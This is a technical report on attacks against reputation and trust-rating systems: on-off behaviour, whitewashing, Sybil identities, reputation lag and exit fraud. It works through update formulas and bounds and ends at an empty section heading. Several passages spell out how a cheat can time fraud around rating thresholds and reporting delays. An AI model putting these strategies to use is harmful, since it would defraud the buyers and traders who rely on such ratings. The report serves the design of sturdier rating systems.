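# Attacks on trust-updating systems: on-off behaviour, whitewashing, Sybil identities and slow poisoning

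## How a system turns conduct into a trust rating

A trust-updating system keeps a rating for every agent (a person, machine or program) in a market or network. The rating is a number that estimates how likely the agent is to behave well. The system revises it as evidence comes in, and other agents consult it before they buy something, download a file or pass on a message. Most of the literature calls these systems "reputation systems". Online auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to run one. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) also describes their use in sensor networks, vehicle networks and systems of software agents, and lists choosing participants for federated learning (many parties training one model together) among the decisions they can automate.

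They also distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, trust is one party's belief about that property, and reputation is a community's assessment of it, based on ratings, reviews and referrals. A rating can be wrong, and some agents have good reason to distort ratings by timing their misconduct, changing or multiplying their identities, or lying about others.

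### From an act to a decision

Suppose a seller ships a parcel late. The buyer becomes a rater, a party whose reports about others feed into their ratings. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposes a scheme for online trade in which the buyer reports a pair of numbers, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. A late but undamaged parcel might count as half a good act and half a bad one. The pair can add up to more for an expensive sale, which keeps many trivial sales from dominating the record. A feedback centre adds the report to the seller's record, recomputes the rating and publishes it. The next buyer looks it up and compares it with a threshold, the rating below which others stop dealing with an agent. Only a completed sale produces new evidence, so a seller who has fallen below the threshold has less chance to change the rating.

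In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru divide the rating process into three parts. The formulation specifies which evidence counts and the formula for combining it. A simple one scores each report +1 or −1 and adds up the scores. The calculation is the algorithm that evaluates the formula, on one server or across many peers. The dissemination delivers the results to whoever needs them. In their view, the formulation sets the upper limit on a system's resistance to attack, so careful engineering of the servers can't make up for a formula that a cheat can exploit. They trace whitewashing, slander and false self-promotion chiefly to the formulation.

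### Three update rules

A good act has the value x = 1 and a bad one has x = 0. Three formulas cover most of the ways designers turn a sequence of these values into a trust rating.

The beta estimate treats the agent as a biased coin with a fixed but unknown probability of behaving well. Before any evidence, every value of that probability is equally likely. After S good acts and F bad ones, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, and the rating is its mean:

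rating = (S + 1) / (S + F + 2)

Seven good acts and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. An agent with no record gets 1/2, which is the newcomer rating, the value a system assigns to an unknown identity. An agent with a hundred good acts and a hundred bad ones also gets 1/2, so the rating alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor β between 0 and 1, which multiplies the old evidence each time a new act arrives:

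S ← βS + x, F ← βF + (1 − x)

With a decay factor of β, an act k steps back carries weight β^k, and the weights of a long history add up to the memory length, 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β). A factor of 0.9 keeps about 10 acts in memory, and a factor of 0.99 keeps about 100. (*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives eight for 0.9 in its running text, but its Proposition 1 gives ten.) The memory length is an effective size, and older acts still count. With β = 0.9, an act ten steps back still has about 35% of its original weight, and the latest ten acts hold only about 65% of the total.

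Forgetting also caps the rating, as Jøsang and Ismail point out. With β = 0.9, the evidence never exceeds the equivalent of ten acts, so even a flawless agent's rating cannot exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore exclude every agent.

ElSalamouny and colleagues work through an extreme case, β = 0.5. Five good acts in a row raise the rating to 0.75, compared with 0.86 under the plain count. One bad act then lowers it to just under 0.5, compared with 0.75 under the plain count.

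The second rule is the moving average:

r ← (1 − ρ)r + ρx

Here ρ, the update speed, is the weight given to the newest observation. The system stores one number per agent, and the designer has to choose the newcomer rating because the formula doesn't supply one. This rule is closely related to the beta estimate with forgetting. *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) starts both counts at 1 and lets those starting values fade along with everything else. Once the total of the two counts settles at 1/(1 − β), the share of good acts in it moves exactly as a moving average with ρ = 1 − β. This version has no ceiling because the starting values fade, whereas Jøsang and Ismail add theirs again at every step. As a rule of thumb, Buchegger and Le Boudec suggest β = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of acts over which the agent's behaviour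 can be assumed to stay the same, but they don't say how to find m.

The third rule averages only the last T observations, where T is the length of the window. Each act counts for 1/T while it is in the window and for nothing once it leaves. The system has to store all T results to know which one to drop next.

The table applies the formulas to an agent that behaves well 100 times and then badly every time. The moving average starts from 0.5.

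| Rule | After 100 good acts | 1 bad act later | 5 bad acts later | 10 bad acts later | Bad acts until the rating is below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, no forgetting | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 43 |
| Beta, β = 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 24 |
| Beta, β = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 4 |
| Window, T = 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4 |

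Memory length has a large effect, but the choice among the three formulas matters little in the last three rows, where the memory length is about ten in each.

### Why a system must forget, and why it must not overreact

ElSalamouny and colleagues say that discounting the past is wrong when an agent behaves according to one fixed probability. But an agent's behaviour can change when a thief takes over an account, an owner repairs a faulty machine, or a company replaces the software behind a name that stays the same. Without forgetting, the victim's good record keeps the rating from dropping below 0.7 until the thief has committed 43 bad acts. An agent that is repaired after 100 bad acts and then behaves perfectly needs 235 good acts to get back to 0.7 without forgetting, and 13 with β = 0.9.

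An agent can perform those 13 acts only if others still deal with it, and below the threshold they may not. Buchegger and Le Boudec therefore also shrink both counts periodically while an agent is idle, which they present as a way for the agent to redeem itself. Under their formula this helps little, because multiplying both counts by the same factor leaves their ratio, and therefore the rating, unchanged. It only gives the next observation, if there is one, more weight. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, the same shrinking would pull an idle agent's rating back toward 0.5, which readmits it only if the threshold is lower than that. Newcomers face a similar problem. With a newcomer rating of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.7, two good acts would be enough to get in, but nobody will take part in them unless the designer raises the newcomer rating or admits new agents on special terms.

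Fast forgetting can penalise honest agents. A bad outcome caused by accident or noise rather than intent, such as a lost parcel or a dropped connection, is an honest error. Hoffman and colleagues describe network peers that forward data faithfully but still end up with a low rating, and without service, because of temporary network trouble. Suppose an honest agent's acts go wrong 5% of the time and the threshold is 0.7. With a window of three, a single failure lowers the rating to 0.67, so the agent is below the threshold about 14% of the time. With a window of ten, it takes four failures, and the agent is below the threshold about 0.1% of the time. However, the longer window also means that a compromised agent can commit four bad acts, rather than one, before its rating falls below the threshold.

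Some designers have given older observations more weight than recent ones to limit the effect of honest errors. One example is CORE, a 2002 system meant to make nodes cooperate in mobile ad hoc networks (wireless networks in which the devices relay each other's traffic). Hoffman and colleagues report that CORE uses this weighting so that an occasional recent lapse has little effect on the final value. This protects honest nodes from bad luck, but it also protects a node that has just turned bad, and the protection lasts longer the better the node's past.

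### First-hand evidence and reports

An agent's own observations are its best evidence, but it seldom has enough of them. In a large network, many agents must decide about each other without having met. A system could prevent false accusations by forbidding agents to report on each other, but *Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2003) concludes that this has more drawbacks than allowing reports and coping with the false ones.

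A system that uses people's reports also needs to judge the people who make them. Jøsang and Ismail weight each report by the rater's own rating, so a report from someone with a long good record counts almost in full, and one from someone with no record is ignored. This assumes that a good seller also reports honestly. Buchegger and Le Boudec object that a node can do its ordinary job well and still lie about its neighbours, and that a node that wants its lies believed has good reason to do the job well. In their design, each node therefore keeps two separate ratings of every other node it cares about, one for service (whether it forwards messages) and one for honesty as a rater (whether its reports are likely to be true).

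The service rating counts first-hand observations at full weight and accepted reports at a small fraction of it, one tenth in the simulations. The receiver accepts a report if the rater's honesty rating is good enough or if the report's claim is close to what the receiver already believes. Every report, accepted or not, also moves the rater's honesty rating slightly up or down according to that closeness. Nodes pass on only what they have seen themselves, never their finished ratings, because reports can be validly added up only if they are independent. Otherwise, a rumour that comes back through three neighbours would count as three observations.

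No node can look up the truth, so the honesty rating measures agreement instead. Buchegger and Le Boudec acknowledge this weakness, since the first witness to a node's misbehaviour will disagree with everyone else. They therefore reduce the influence of a rater whose reports stand out, but don't punish it.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker throughout is an agent with legitimate access who knows the update rule, including β, ρ or T, and can see or estimate its own rating. Auction sites display ratings openly, and where a system hides them, an agent can still apply the formula to its own conduct, though it has to guess what others have reported. Hoffman and colleagues likewise assume that all attackers are insiders. Some are selfish and want a better rating than they deserve, while others are malicious and want to ruin somebody else's rating or the system itself. Either kind may work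 alone or in a group. The attacker here cannot forge signatures, alter stored ratings or knock the server offline. Those attacks would work against any update rule, so they don't help us decide how fast a rating should move.

An early case shows that manipulating trust ratings takes only ordinary skill. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up by praising each other and by making honest sales first. The buyer's suspicion just before paying, rather than any formula, stopped them.

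Such an attacker can work in four ways. In whitewashing, it abandons an account with a bad record and opens a new one, which makes sense wherever getting a new account is less of a burden than keeping a bad record. In a Sybil attack, one owner uses many accounts to pass for a crowd, which works because most rules count accounts and not owners. An attacker can also file false reports, and in slow poisoning a patient rater keeps each falsehood small enough to look like ordinary disagreement. In an on-off attack, the agent behaves well until its rating is high, then behaves badly while the rating lasts. This requires no second account, accomplice or false report.

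## The on-off attack: earning a rating and spending it

Sun, Han and colleagues (2006) use a four-stage example in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* to show how the success of an on-off attack depends on the forgetting factor. In the example, an agent performs 100 good acts, then 100 bad acts, then does nothing for a while, and then behaves well again.

If the system never discounts old evidence, the agent stays trusted through the second stage. The plain beta estimate gives it a rating of 101/(102 + b) after b bad acts, so it takes a hundred betrayals in a row to bring the rating down to 1/2, where a newcomer starts.

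With fast forgetting, the rating collapses but also recovers. At β = 0.9, it starts the second stage at 0.92, drops below 1/2 at the seventh bad act and ends near 0.08. The agent then stops acting. If the system discounts old evidence as time passes, and not just when a new act arrives, nearly all the bad evidence has faded after 50 idle steps and the rating is back at 0.49. Four good acts then lift it above 0.8, whereas the agent would need 19 without the pause.

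Sun and colleagues conclude that the attacker gains at any fixed forgetting factor. A factor near 1 lets it do a lot of damage before the rating reacts, and a low one lets it wait until the system has forgotten. (Their own remedy is to vary the factor so that bad acts stay in memory longer than good ones.)

That conclusion seems right, but how much the agent gains by waiting depends heavily on the threshold. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, waiting can't raise the rating above 1/2, so with a threshold of 0.8 the agent still has to find someone willing to take part in those four good acts. With a threshold of 0.4, it needs no good acts and can commit a bad act every eleven or twelve steps indefinitely, waiting in between. This works because the formula discounts past acts as time passes, even when the agent does nothing. Waiting wouldn't help under a rule that changes the rating only when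 the agent acts, such as the plain moving average.

### How many bad acts a good record covers

Suppose from now on that the threshold is 0.8 and that only acts change the rating. After 100 good acts, the plain beta estimate stays above the threshold through 24 bad ones, which lower it to 101/126, or 0.802. The 25th lowers it to 0.795, but the agent can still commit that act because its partner checks the rating beforehand. A moving average that starts at 1 falls to (1 − ρ)^b after b bad acts, so it stays above the threshold through 22 bad acts at ρ = 0.01 and 2 at ρ = 0.1.

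The limits of 24 and 22 bad acts are close only because the record is 100 acts long. The plain count allows roughly one bad act for every four good ones in the record, however long ago the good ones were. After 1,000 good acts, it allows 249 bad ones. The moving average can't rise above 1, so at ρ = 0.01 it allows 22 whether the agent has behaved well for a month or for twenty years.

*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) simulates this kind of patient attacker in a supply chain for computer chips. Its "sleeper agents" behave well for 500,000 transactions and then defect more often. Under the plain beta estimate, an agent with a flawless record of that length could commit almost 125,000 bad acts before its score fell below 0.8. The paper's scheme raises a score by fixed steps and cuts it by a proportion, so a long good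 record doesn't protect an agent in this way.

### Why speed drops out in the long run

A slow moving average allows a longer burst of bad acts, but the agent must then behave well for longer to restore its rating. These effects nearly cancel for an agent that stays in the system. The following argument was derived for this report from the update rule alone and is not a published theorem.

Write rₜ for the rating just before act t, and xₜ for the value of that act. The moving average gives

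rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + ρ(xₜ − rₜ), and therefore rₜ − xₜ = (rₜ − rₜ₊₁)/ρ

Add this up over n acts. On the right-hand side every rating except the first and the last cancels, which leaves

Σ(rₜ − xₜ) = (r₁ − rₙ₊₁)/ρ

The left-hand side is the total amount by which the ratings overstated the agent's conduct. For example, with ρ = 0.1, two bad acts lower a rating of 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81. The ratings before the two acts sum to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the right-hand side is also (1 − 0.81)/0.1 = 1.9.

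Now suppose the agent must keep its rating at θ or higher. Each rₜ is then at least θ, and the rating can fall by at most 1 − θ between the first act and the last. With those two facts, the sum gives a limit on the number of bad acts in a career of n acts:

bad acts ≤ (1 − θ)(n + 1/ρ)

The term with n doesn't depend on ρ, so in the long run the agent can misbehave in at most a share 1 − θ of its acts, at any update speed. The update speed affects only the other term, (1 − θ)/ρ, which is a one-off allowance of extra bad acts. With a threshold of 0.8, the limit over 1,000 acts is 202 bad acts at ρ = 0.1 and 220 at ρ = 0.01. The slower system barely helps an agent that plans to stay for years, but the extra bad acts may be nearly all that matters to one that plans to leave next week.

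Near the threshold, at a rating of 0.8, a bad act lowers the rating by 0.8ρ and a good act raises it by 0.2ρ. A bad act therefore lowers the rating four times as much as a good act raises it, whatever the value of ρ.

The argument assumes that everyone observes every act correctly and at once, that all acts have equal stakes, that the agent keeps one identity, and that nobody files false reports. It also assumes that only acts move the rating, which rules out the clock-based forgetting that helps Sun and colleagues' agent. The result also holds if the rating uses a window of T acts instead of the moving average. An agent that must stay at θ or higher can then commit at most (1 − θ)T bad acts in any T consecutive ones, so the long-run share of bad acts is the same and the stock again grows with the memory.

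An attacker doesn't quite reach the limit. If an agent misbehaves whenever it can do so without its rating dropping below 0.8, about 19.5% of its acts are bad at ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0.1, only one act in seven is bad, or 14.3%, because each bad act lowers the rating so much that the agent has to climb back to 0.89 before the next. Fast updating therefore helps a little against an attacker that stays, but only because the rating moves in coarser steps.

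On these assumptions, swinging between very good and very bad conduct is also a poor plan. When an agent starts and ends at the same rating, the changes in its rating sum to zero, so its share of bad acts equals one minus its average rating. Time spent far above the threshold therefore lowers the share of bad acts an attacker can commit. At ρ = 0.01, an agent that repeatedly climbs to 0.99 and then behaves badly until its rating falls to 0.8 needs 298 good acts for every 21 bad ones. Its share of bad acts is 6.6%, a third of what it would get by staying just above the threshold.

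In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) use the term "surplus trust" for something close to hovering. Where each sale requires a certain amount of trust, a seller with constant sales keeps earning more trust than those sales require, and can use the extra to cheat without penalty.

Large swings in behaviour make sense only when some moments are worth more to the attacker than others. *ReDS* (2012), which adds ratings to distributed hash tables (peer-to-peer networks that find data by passing a lookup from node to node), examines one such case, the "oscillation attack". The attacker owns several nodes and turns them all malicious at once, so that it risks their ratings only when its chance of altering a lookup is greatest. According to the paper's analysis, the attack has limited power that declines over time, because the attacker either loses chances to attack while it rebuilds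 its score or keeps a low score and loses chances continually. At some settings, the other nodes effectively never select the attacker again after its first attack.

This agrees with the bound above and is in places stronger, since at those settings the attacker loses nearly all its chances rather than four in five. But the analysis holds the honest node's score fixed. Real honest nodes make errors, so their scores fluctuate, which makes an attacker with a middling score harder to identify.

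Honest error also prevents a designer from raising the threshold until the attacker can no longer cheat, because any allowance for accidents also permits some deliberate cheating. With θ = 0.95, the attacker can cheat in at most 5% of its acts. But an honest agent that fails 5% of the time has an average rating of 0.95, so it would spend much of its time below the threshold.

### Small honest deals and one large fraud

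The bound applies to the number of acts, but a cheat usually cares about money. Kerr and Cohen use the term "value imbalance" for systems that give every review the same weight regardless of the size of the sale. A seller can then be honest in many small sales and cheat in a very large one.

A seller might complete 100 honest sales at $10 each, then take $5,000 for something that never ships. The plain beta estimate would fall from 0.99 to 0.98. The fraud would account for less than 1% of the seller's deals but 83% of the money buyers paid.

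The obvious remedy is to weight each act by its value, which Jøsang and Ismail's reports already allow. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) builds this weighting into the update itself, so the reward for honesty and the penalty for dishonesty both grow with the size of the deal. If every $10 counts as one unit of evidence, the same fraud lowers the beta estimate from 0.99 to 0.17.

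The sum derivation carries over to a weighted moving average. Let an act of value v move the rating by ρv(x − r), with ρv no greater than 1. The same cancellation gives

Σv(r − x) = (first rating − last rating)/ρ

If ratings are weighted by transaction value, an agent that must keep its rating at θ or higher can cheat on at most a share 1 − θ of the value it trades in the long run. The weighting makes the limit apply to value, which is what matters to the victims.

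Gaur and Sharma claim that scaling the reward and penalty "negates any benefit" of the value imbalance attack. It probably removes most of the benefit for a seller who intends to keep trading, because small sales now raise his rating only slightly and a large fraud ruins it. But the penalty arrives after the deal. A seller whose rating is already above the threshold can still defraud a buyer of $5,000, and a final rating of 0.17 won't matter to him if he has no further use for the account. Preventing this fraud takes a limit on the size of the next deal or a deposit that the seller forfeits if he cheats, not just a better rating formula.

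Their framework does make the account harder to build. New sellers start at zero, and a buyer never again deals with a newcomer who cheats before reaching a minimum rating. A fraudster therefore has to do a fair amount of honest business first, though he also makes a normal profit on it.

### Cheating before the reports arrive

Kerr and Cohen describe a weakness they call "reputation lag". A mail-order buyer pays before the goods are shipped, and learns that the seller has cheated only after the processing and shipping times have passed. In the meantime, the seller can go on cheating a "virtually unlimited number of times".

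Kerr and Cohen test attacks of this family in a simulated market with 1,000 products, 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers are honest, a third cheat at random half the time, and a third follow the attack under study. Feedback on a sale arrives 14 days after the sale. The buyers always report truthfully and share their reports with everyone, which gives the rating systems the best possible conditions. The attackers nevertheless cheated successfully, and they did so without knowing which rating system the market was using. (The proportion of cheats is high, as Kerr and Cohen acknowledge. They reply that successful cheating would attract more cheats anyway.)

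A 14-day reporting delay can matter more than update speed. Suppose a seller with a rating of 1 makes ten sales a day and starts to cheat on all of them. For the first 14 days, all incoming reports concern his earlier, honest sales. By the time the first ten bad reports arrive, he has cheated 140 buyers. At ρ = 0.1, those reports lower his rating to 0.35 and he can no longer sell. At ρ = 0.01, he lasts two more days and cheats 160 buyers in total. The table compares these figures with those for immediate reports.

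| Threshold 0.8 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad acts in a row, from a rating of 1, until the rating is below the threshold | 23 | 3 |
| The same with ten sales a day and reports 14 days late | 160 | 140 |
| Long-run share of bad acts for an agent that hovers above the threshold | 19.5% | 14.3% |

The fast system cuts the burst by a factor of nearly eight when reports are immediate, but by only an eighth when they are late. Doubling ρ again would make no difference, so a designer dealing with late reports would do better to get them in sooner.

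A delay in reporting does not, however, raise the long-run limit on the share of bad acts, 1 − θ, for an agent that stays. If reports arrive D acts late, the ratings still track the agent's conduct, but D acts behind, so the delay can add at most D bad acts to the total, once. Delay should therefore matter most to an attacker that is about to leave.

Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, find just that in a simulation where the delay comes from gossip. They connect 400 users in a network, and neighbours exchange everything they know about the attacker at random moments. The attacker can approach any user. Each user counts the honest deals and the cheats it has heard of, and refuses to deal once the cheats exceed the deals by more than four. (This is a plain count without forgetting, so the figures don't translate directly into values of ρ.)

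If users shared news instantly, an attacker that only cheats would succeed five times in all. With slow gossip, it can in theory succeed five times with each user, or 2,000 times in total. The actual number falls between these limits and depends on how fast the attacker acts compared with how fast users talk. In the simulation, the attacker's success follows a rising S-shaped curve when plotted against speed on a logarithmic scale. The curve reaches its midpoint when the attacker acts as often as conversations take place across the whole network.

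Honest deals help the attacker much more in some orders than in others. When they are scattered at random among the cheats, the attacker gets about one extra cheat from each. The average gain was 64.22 cheats from 64 honest deals and 255.95 from 256. Sirur and Muller point out that this is the result one would expect with no delay. Random waits in between made the result slightly worse for the attacker, because bad news spreads during a pause as well as good.

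The attacker's best plan was to perform all the honest deals first, wait until every user had heard of them, and only then start to cheat, because each user will tolerate one more cheat for every honest deal they know about. If no user heard about anyone else's bad experience, a single honest deal could allow up to 400 cheats, and Sirur and Muller's formula for the maximum gives 27,600 cheats for 64 deals. No real attacker would get close to that, since it would have to act far faster than its victims talk, and Sirur and Muller say that an attacker can't raise its speed without limit. The order of honest deals and cheats is the more useful finding. It makes the plan an on-off attack with one cycle, which they describe as an exit strategy.

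The same ordering leaves traces that a market operator could look for. Sirur and Muller mention an earlier detector, by Sänger and Pernul, which looks for a rise in the number of sales and a growing delay before buyers rate them, caused by the seller withholding deliveries. An operator who sees many unrated sales building up under one account doesn't have to wait for complaints. But a legitimate seller with a holiday rush and a slow courier would produce much the same pattern.

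### The last round

A rating deters an agent from cheating only if the agent would lose future business as a result. A seller who is about to leave has no future business to lose, which Kerr and Cohen call the exit problem. They consider it extremely difficult to combat and say it affects most trust systems, including the beta system.

In their simulated market, an honest seller earns a quarter of the selling price, while a cheat who ships nothing keeps all of it, so one fraud brings in as much as four honest sales. Even if a single fraud ended a seller's career immediately, it would earn him more than honesty whenever he expected to make fewer than three further sales at that price.

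In practice, cheating doesn't end a seller's career immediately. Suppose a seller with a rating of 1 knows that he has 100 sales left, all at the same price. If he stays honest, he will earn 25 times that price. If he cheats only in a final burst, with immediate reports and a threshold of 0.8, he can commit 3 frauds at ρ = 0.1 and earn 27.25 times the price, a gain of 9%. At the slower update speed of ρ = 0.01, he can commit 23 and earn 42.25 times the price, a gain of 69%. If reports arrive 14 days late and he makes ten sales a day, he can cheat on all 100 sales at either speed and earn four times as much as he would by staying honest.

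Exit fraud combines the earlier relaxations. A departing seller would choose his largest deals, fit them into the reporting delay and use up whatever is left of his rating. The long-run bound doesn't restrain him because he doesn't plan to keep trading.

### What sellers did before they left

Field evidence on exits is harder to interpret than a simulation because nobody observes what a seller intends. In the best-known study, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Cabral and Hortacsu assembled a panel of eBay sellers' feedback histories. In the first week of January 2004, they checked which of the 819 sellers in their sample were still in business. Of these, 152 had made no transactions in the previous 45 days, and another 61 had bought something but sold nothing. They could no longer find the feedback records for 104 more.

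They found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and that just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. One would expect this if some sellers stopped caring about their ratings once they had decided to leave, and perhaps exploited what remained of their good reputation.

There are more innocent explanations. A failing business may ship late and leave emails unanswered, and its owner may close it for reasons unrelated to fraud. Complaints could also lead to the closure, if a run of bad luck prompts them and they drive away so many buyers that the seller gives up. The figures are consistent with deliberate exit fraud, but they also fit these explanations, and they don't imply that most departing sellers were cheats.

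The same study gives some idea of what a seller has to lose. When a seller received his first negative feedback, his weekly sales growth went from plus 5% to minus 8%. Later negatives had nowhere near as much impact, but they arrived 25% faster than the first one had. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu explain the acceleration with a model in which a seller whose reputation has fallen has less reason to make an effort, so that worse service and more complaints follow. On that account the first bad mark weakens the deterrent against the next. (Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint against him, which would speed up the negatives without any change in his conduct.)

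The earlier version also describes how sellers could cheaply build up favourable feedback by buying things on eBay before they sold anything, since buyers who paid promptly also got good ratings. Cabral and Hortacsu call this "buying a reputation". It resembles the first half of a value imbalance attack, but in their model the better sellers have more to gain from it, so a record full of small purchases isn't evidence of bad intent.

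Intent was much clearer in March 2015, when the administrators of Evolution, then one of the largest drug markets on the dark web, shut the site and disappeared with the bitcoin they were holding in escrow. Press reports at the time valued it at about $12 million. The administrators ran the market rather than selling on it, but they too had earned trust by paying out reliably for more than a year. Because they held the money from many open orders in escrow, they could steal from everyone at once, and no trader's report could have warned the others in time.

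## How long a rating should remember

A seller who plans to close his account next week benefits only once from a long memory, because it lets his last burst of fraud run longer. Most sellers plan to keep trading. Lying earns them money now but lowers their rating later, so a designer can look for the memory length at which they lose more from the lower rating than they gain from the lie.

In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) model a market that displays a seller's average rating over his last T transactions. Buyers pay more when the average is higher. The seller weighs the extra money from exaggerating an item's description against the lower prices he will get afterwards. Aperjis and Johari look for the value of T that keeps honesty profitable under the widest range of conditions.

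### Intensity against duration

One dishonest sale lowers the average by 1/T, and the bad rating stays in the window for the next T sales. A longer window therefore weakens the penalty and prolongs it. Whether the two effects cancel depends on the seller's patience, which economists express as a discount factor δ: he values a dollar from his next sale at δ dollars today. (A seller with a one-in-ten chance of quitting after each sale behaves as if δ were 0.9 or less.)

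In the simplest case the price rises in a straight line with the score, and a perfect score earns a premium b over a score of zero. A single lie then costs the seller

penalty = (b/T)(δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

At δ = 0.9 this comes to 0.59b for a window of 10 and 0.09b for a window of 100. Suppose the premium b is $20 and a lie brings in an extra $5. The lie costs the seller $11.72 in later sales with the shorter window and $1.80 with the longer one, so lying is profitable only with the longer window.

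A moving average gives a similar result. One lie lowers the rating by ρ, each later sale multiplies the gap by 1 − ρ, and the discounted total penalty is bρδ/(1 − δ(1 − ρ)). The table gives the penalty for one lie as a share of b.

| Rule | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window, T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Window, T = 10 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Window, T = 100 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
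| Moving average, ρ = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Moving average, ρ = 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

A seller who didn't discount would lose exactly b under all of these rules, because T losses of b/T add up to b. (The update speed cancelled out of the long-run limit on cheating in a similar way.) So with a straight-line price, memory length affects the incentive only through impatience. The discount applies from one sale to the next, and a shop with ten sales a day has little reason to be impatient between sales. The right-hand column is probably the relevant one for such a shop, and the choice of window hardly matters there, though it matters a great deal for someone who sells a used car every few years.

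In the straight-line case, the shortest possible window, one sale, also deters best at any discount, because the penalty is an average of δ, δ² and so on up to δ^T, and each extra term is smaller than those before it. But few designers would want that window, because a single honest error or false report would wipe out a good seller's whole premium.

### When a longer window deters more

Aperjis and Johari prove that the best window of past sales to count in a rating grows with a seller's patience and shrinks as the seller's quality rises. Under a long window, patient sellers tend to be more truthful and high-quality sellers less truthful. If the price is linear in the score, however, the best window is one sale for every seller, whatever their patience or quality. A longer window can be best only if the price is nonlinear in the score.

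If buyers pay the premium only to sellers with a spotless record, a seller with one bad rating loses the full premium for as long as that rating stays in the window, and good ratings don't dilute it. At δ = 0.9, the lie costs the seller 5.9 times the premium with a window of 10 and 9 times with a window of 100, so the longer window deters lying more.

However, it does so only for the first lie. A second lie on the next sale spoils the record for just one more sale, at the far end of the window. With a window of 10, that costs about a third of one premium. With a window of 100, it costs almost nothing, and each further lie over the next fifty sales costs less than a twentieth of a premium. The eBay sellers in Cabral and Hortacsu's panel loosely fit this pattern, since their first negative rating caused most of the harm and later ones came faster.

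A simple threshold example, which is not Aperjis and Johari's own, shows how a seller's patience and quality affect the expected cost of a bad rating. Buyers pay a premium to any seller whose score, the share of good ratings in the window, is at least 0.7. Quality is the share of honest sales that buyers rate as good. The seller needs all three ratings to be good with a window of three, and at least seven with a window of ten. A bad rating costs him a premium only on sales where it is what puts his score below 0.7. Its expected cost is the premium times the chance of this on each sale while the rating stays in the window, added up with later sales discounted.

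| Quality | Discount δ | Cost of a bad rating, T = 3 | Cost of a bad rating, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.9 | 2.34 premiums | 0.003 |
| 98% | 0.99 | 2.82 | 0.006 |
| 77% | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| 77% | 0.99 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| 70% | 0.99 | 1.44 | 2.53 |

The 98% seller nearly always has nine or ten good ratings in a window of ten, so one lie makes no difference to him and the longer window barely deters him. The 70% seller is often right at the threshold, where every rating matters, so the longer window prolongs a serious penalty. Deterring the 77% seller takes the short window if he is impatient and the long one if he is patient.

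A market usually applies one window to sellers of every kind. In this example, lengthening the window from three to ten adds a moderate deterrent for mediocre sellers but removes nearly all of the deterrent for the best ones. An operator who cares most about the best sellers, perhaps because they handle most of the trade, would pick the shorter window and accept that it penalises more honest sellers by accident.

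### Publishing ratings in batches

A designer can also choose when to publish ratings. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, compares publishing each rating as it arrives with updating a seller's profile only every k transactions, using a summary of the latest k ratings. In his model, ratings are noisy, and every seller can deliver good quality but can save money by not doing so (pure moral hazard). If honest sellers earn a high enough margin on each sale, updating in batches can sustain more cooperation and more efficient trade than publishing each rating immediately. Dellarocas also derives expressions for the best k.

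Withholding information helps because it limits the losses from punishing honest sellers by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest sale gets a bad rating 10% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time, and that cheating on one sale earns the seller an extra g.

If buyers react to each rating, lying raises a seller's chance of punishment by 40 percentage points. To deter lying, the punishment, a loss of future business, must therefore cost the seller at least 2.5g, where g is the gain from a lie. Honest sellers are also punished after one sale in ten, which costs them an average of 0.25g per sale in lost trade that benefits no one.

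If the market instead publishes ratings in pairs, and buyers punish only when both are bad, an honest seller is punished 1% of the time. One lie raises that to 5%, so the punishment must be worth 25g to deter it. The expected loss to an honest seller is then 0.25g per pair, or 0.125g per sale, which is half the original waste. With batches of three it falls to a third, because a single threat of punishment deters lying in all three sales.

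The example also shows that when margins are thin, large batches leave the threat of punishment too weak. The required punishment grows tenfold with each extra sale in the batch, from 2.5g to 25g to 250g, but the most buyers can take away is all of the seller's future profit. At a discount of 0.99, that profit is worth about a hundred times his margin, so a batch of two requires a margin of roughly 0.25g and a batch of three requires 2.5g.

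This reasoning fails if the seller can see his own ratings before buyers do. A good rating on the first sale of a pair rules out punishment, so he can safely cheat on the second. Batching also delays the release of ratings, which lets a departing seller commit a few more frauds before anyone can react. Batching therefore seems best suited to markets where sellers stay for a long time and can't easily tell how satisfied an individual buyer was.

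### Does it pay to build a score and run it down?

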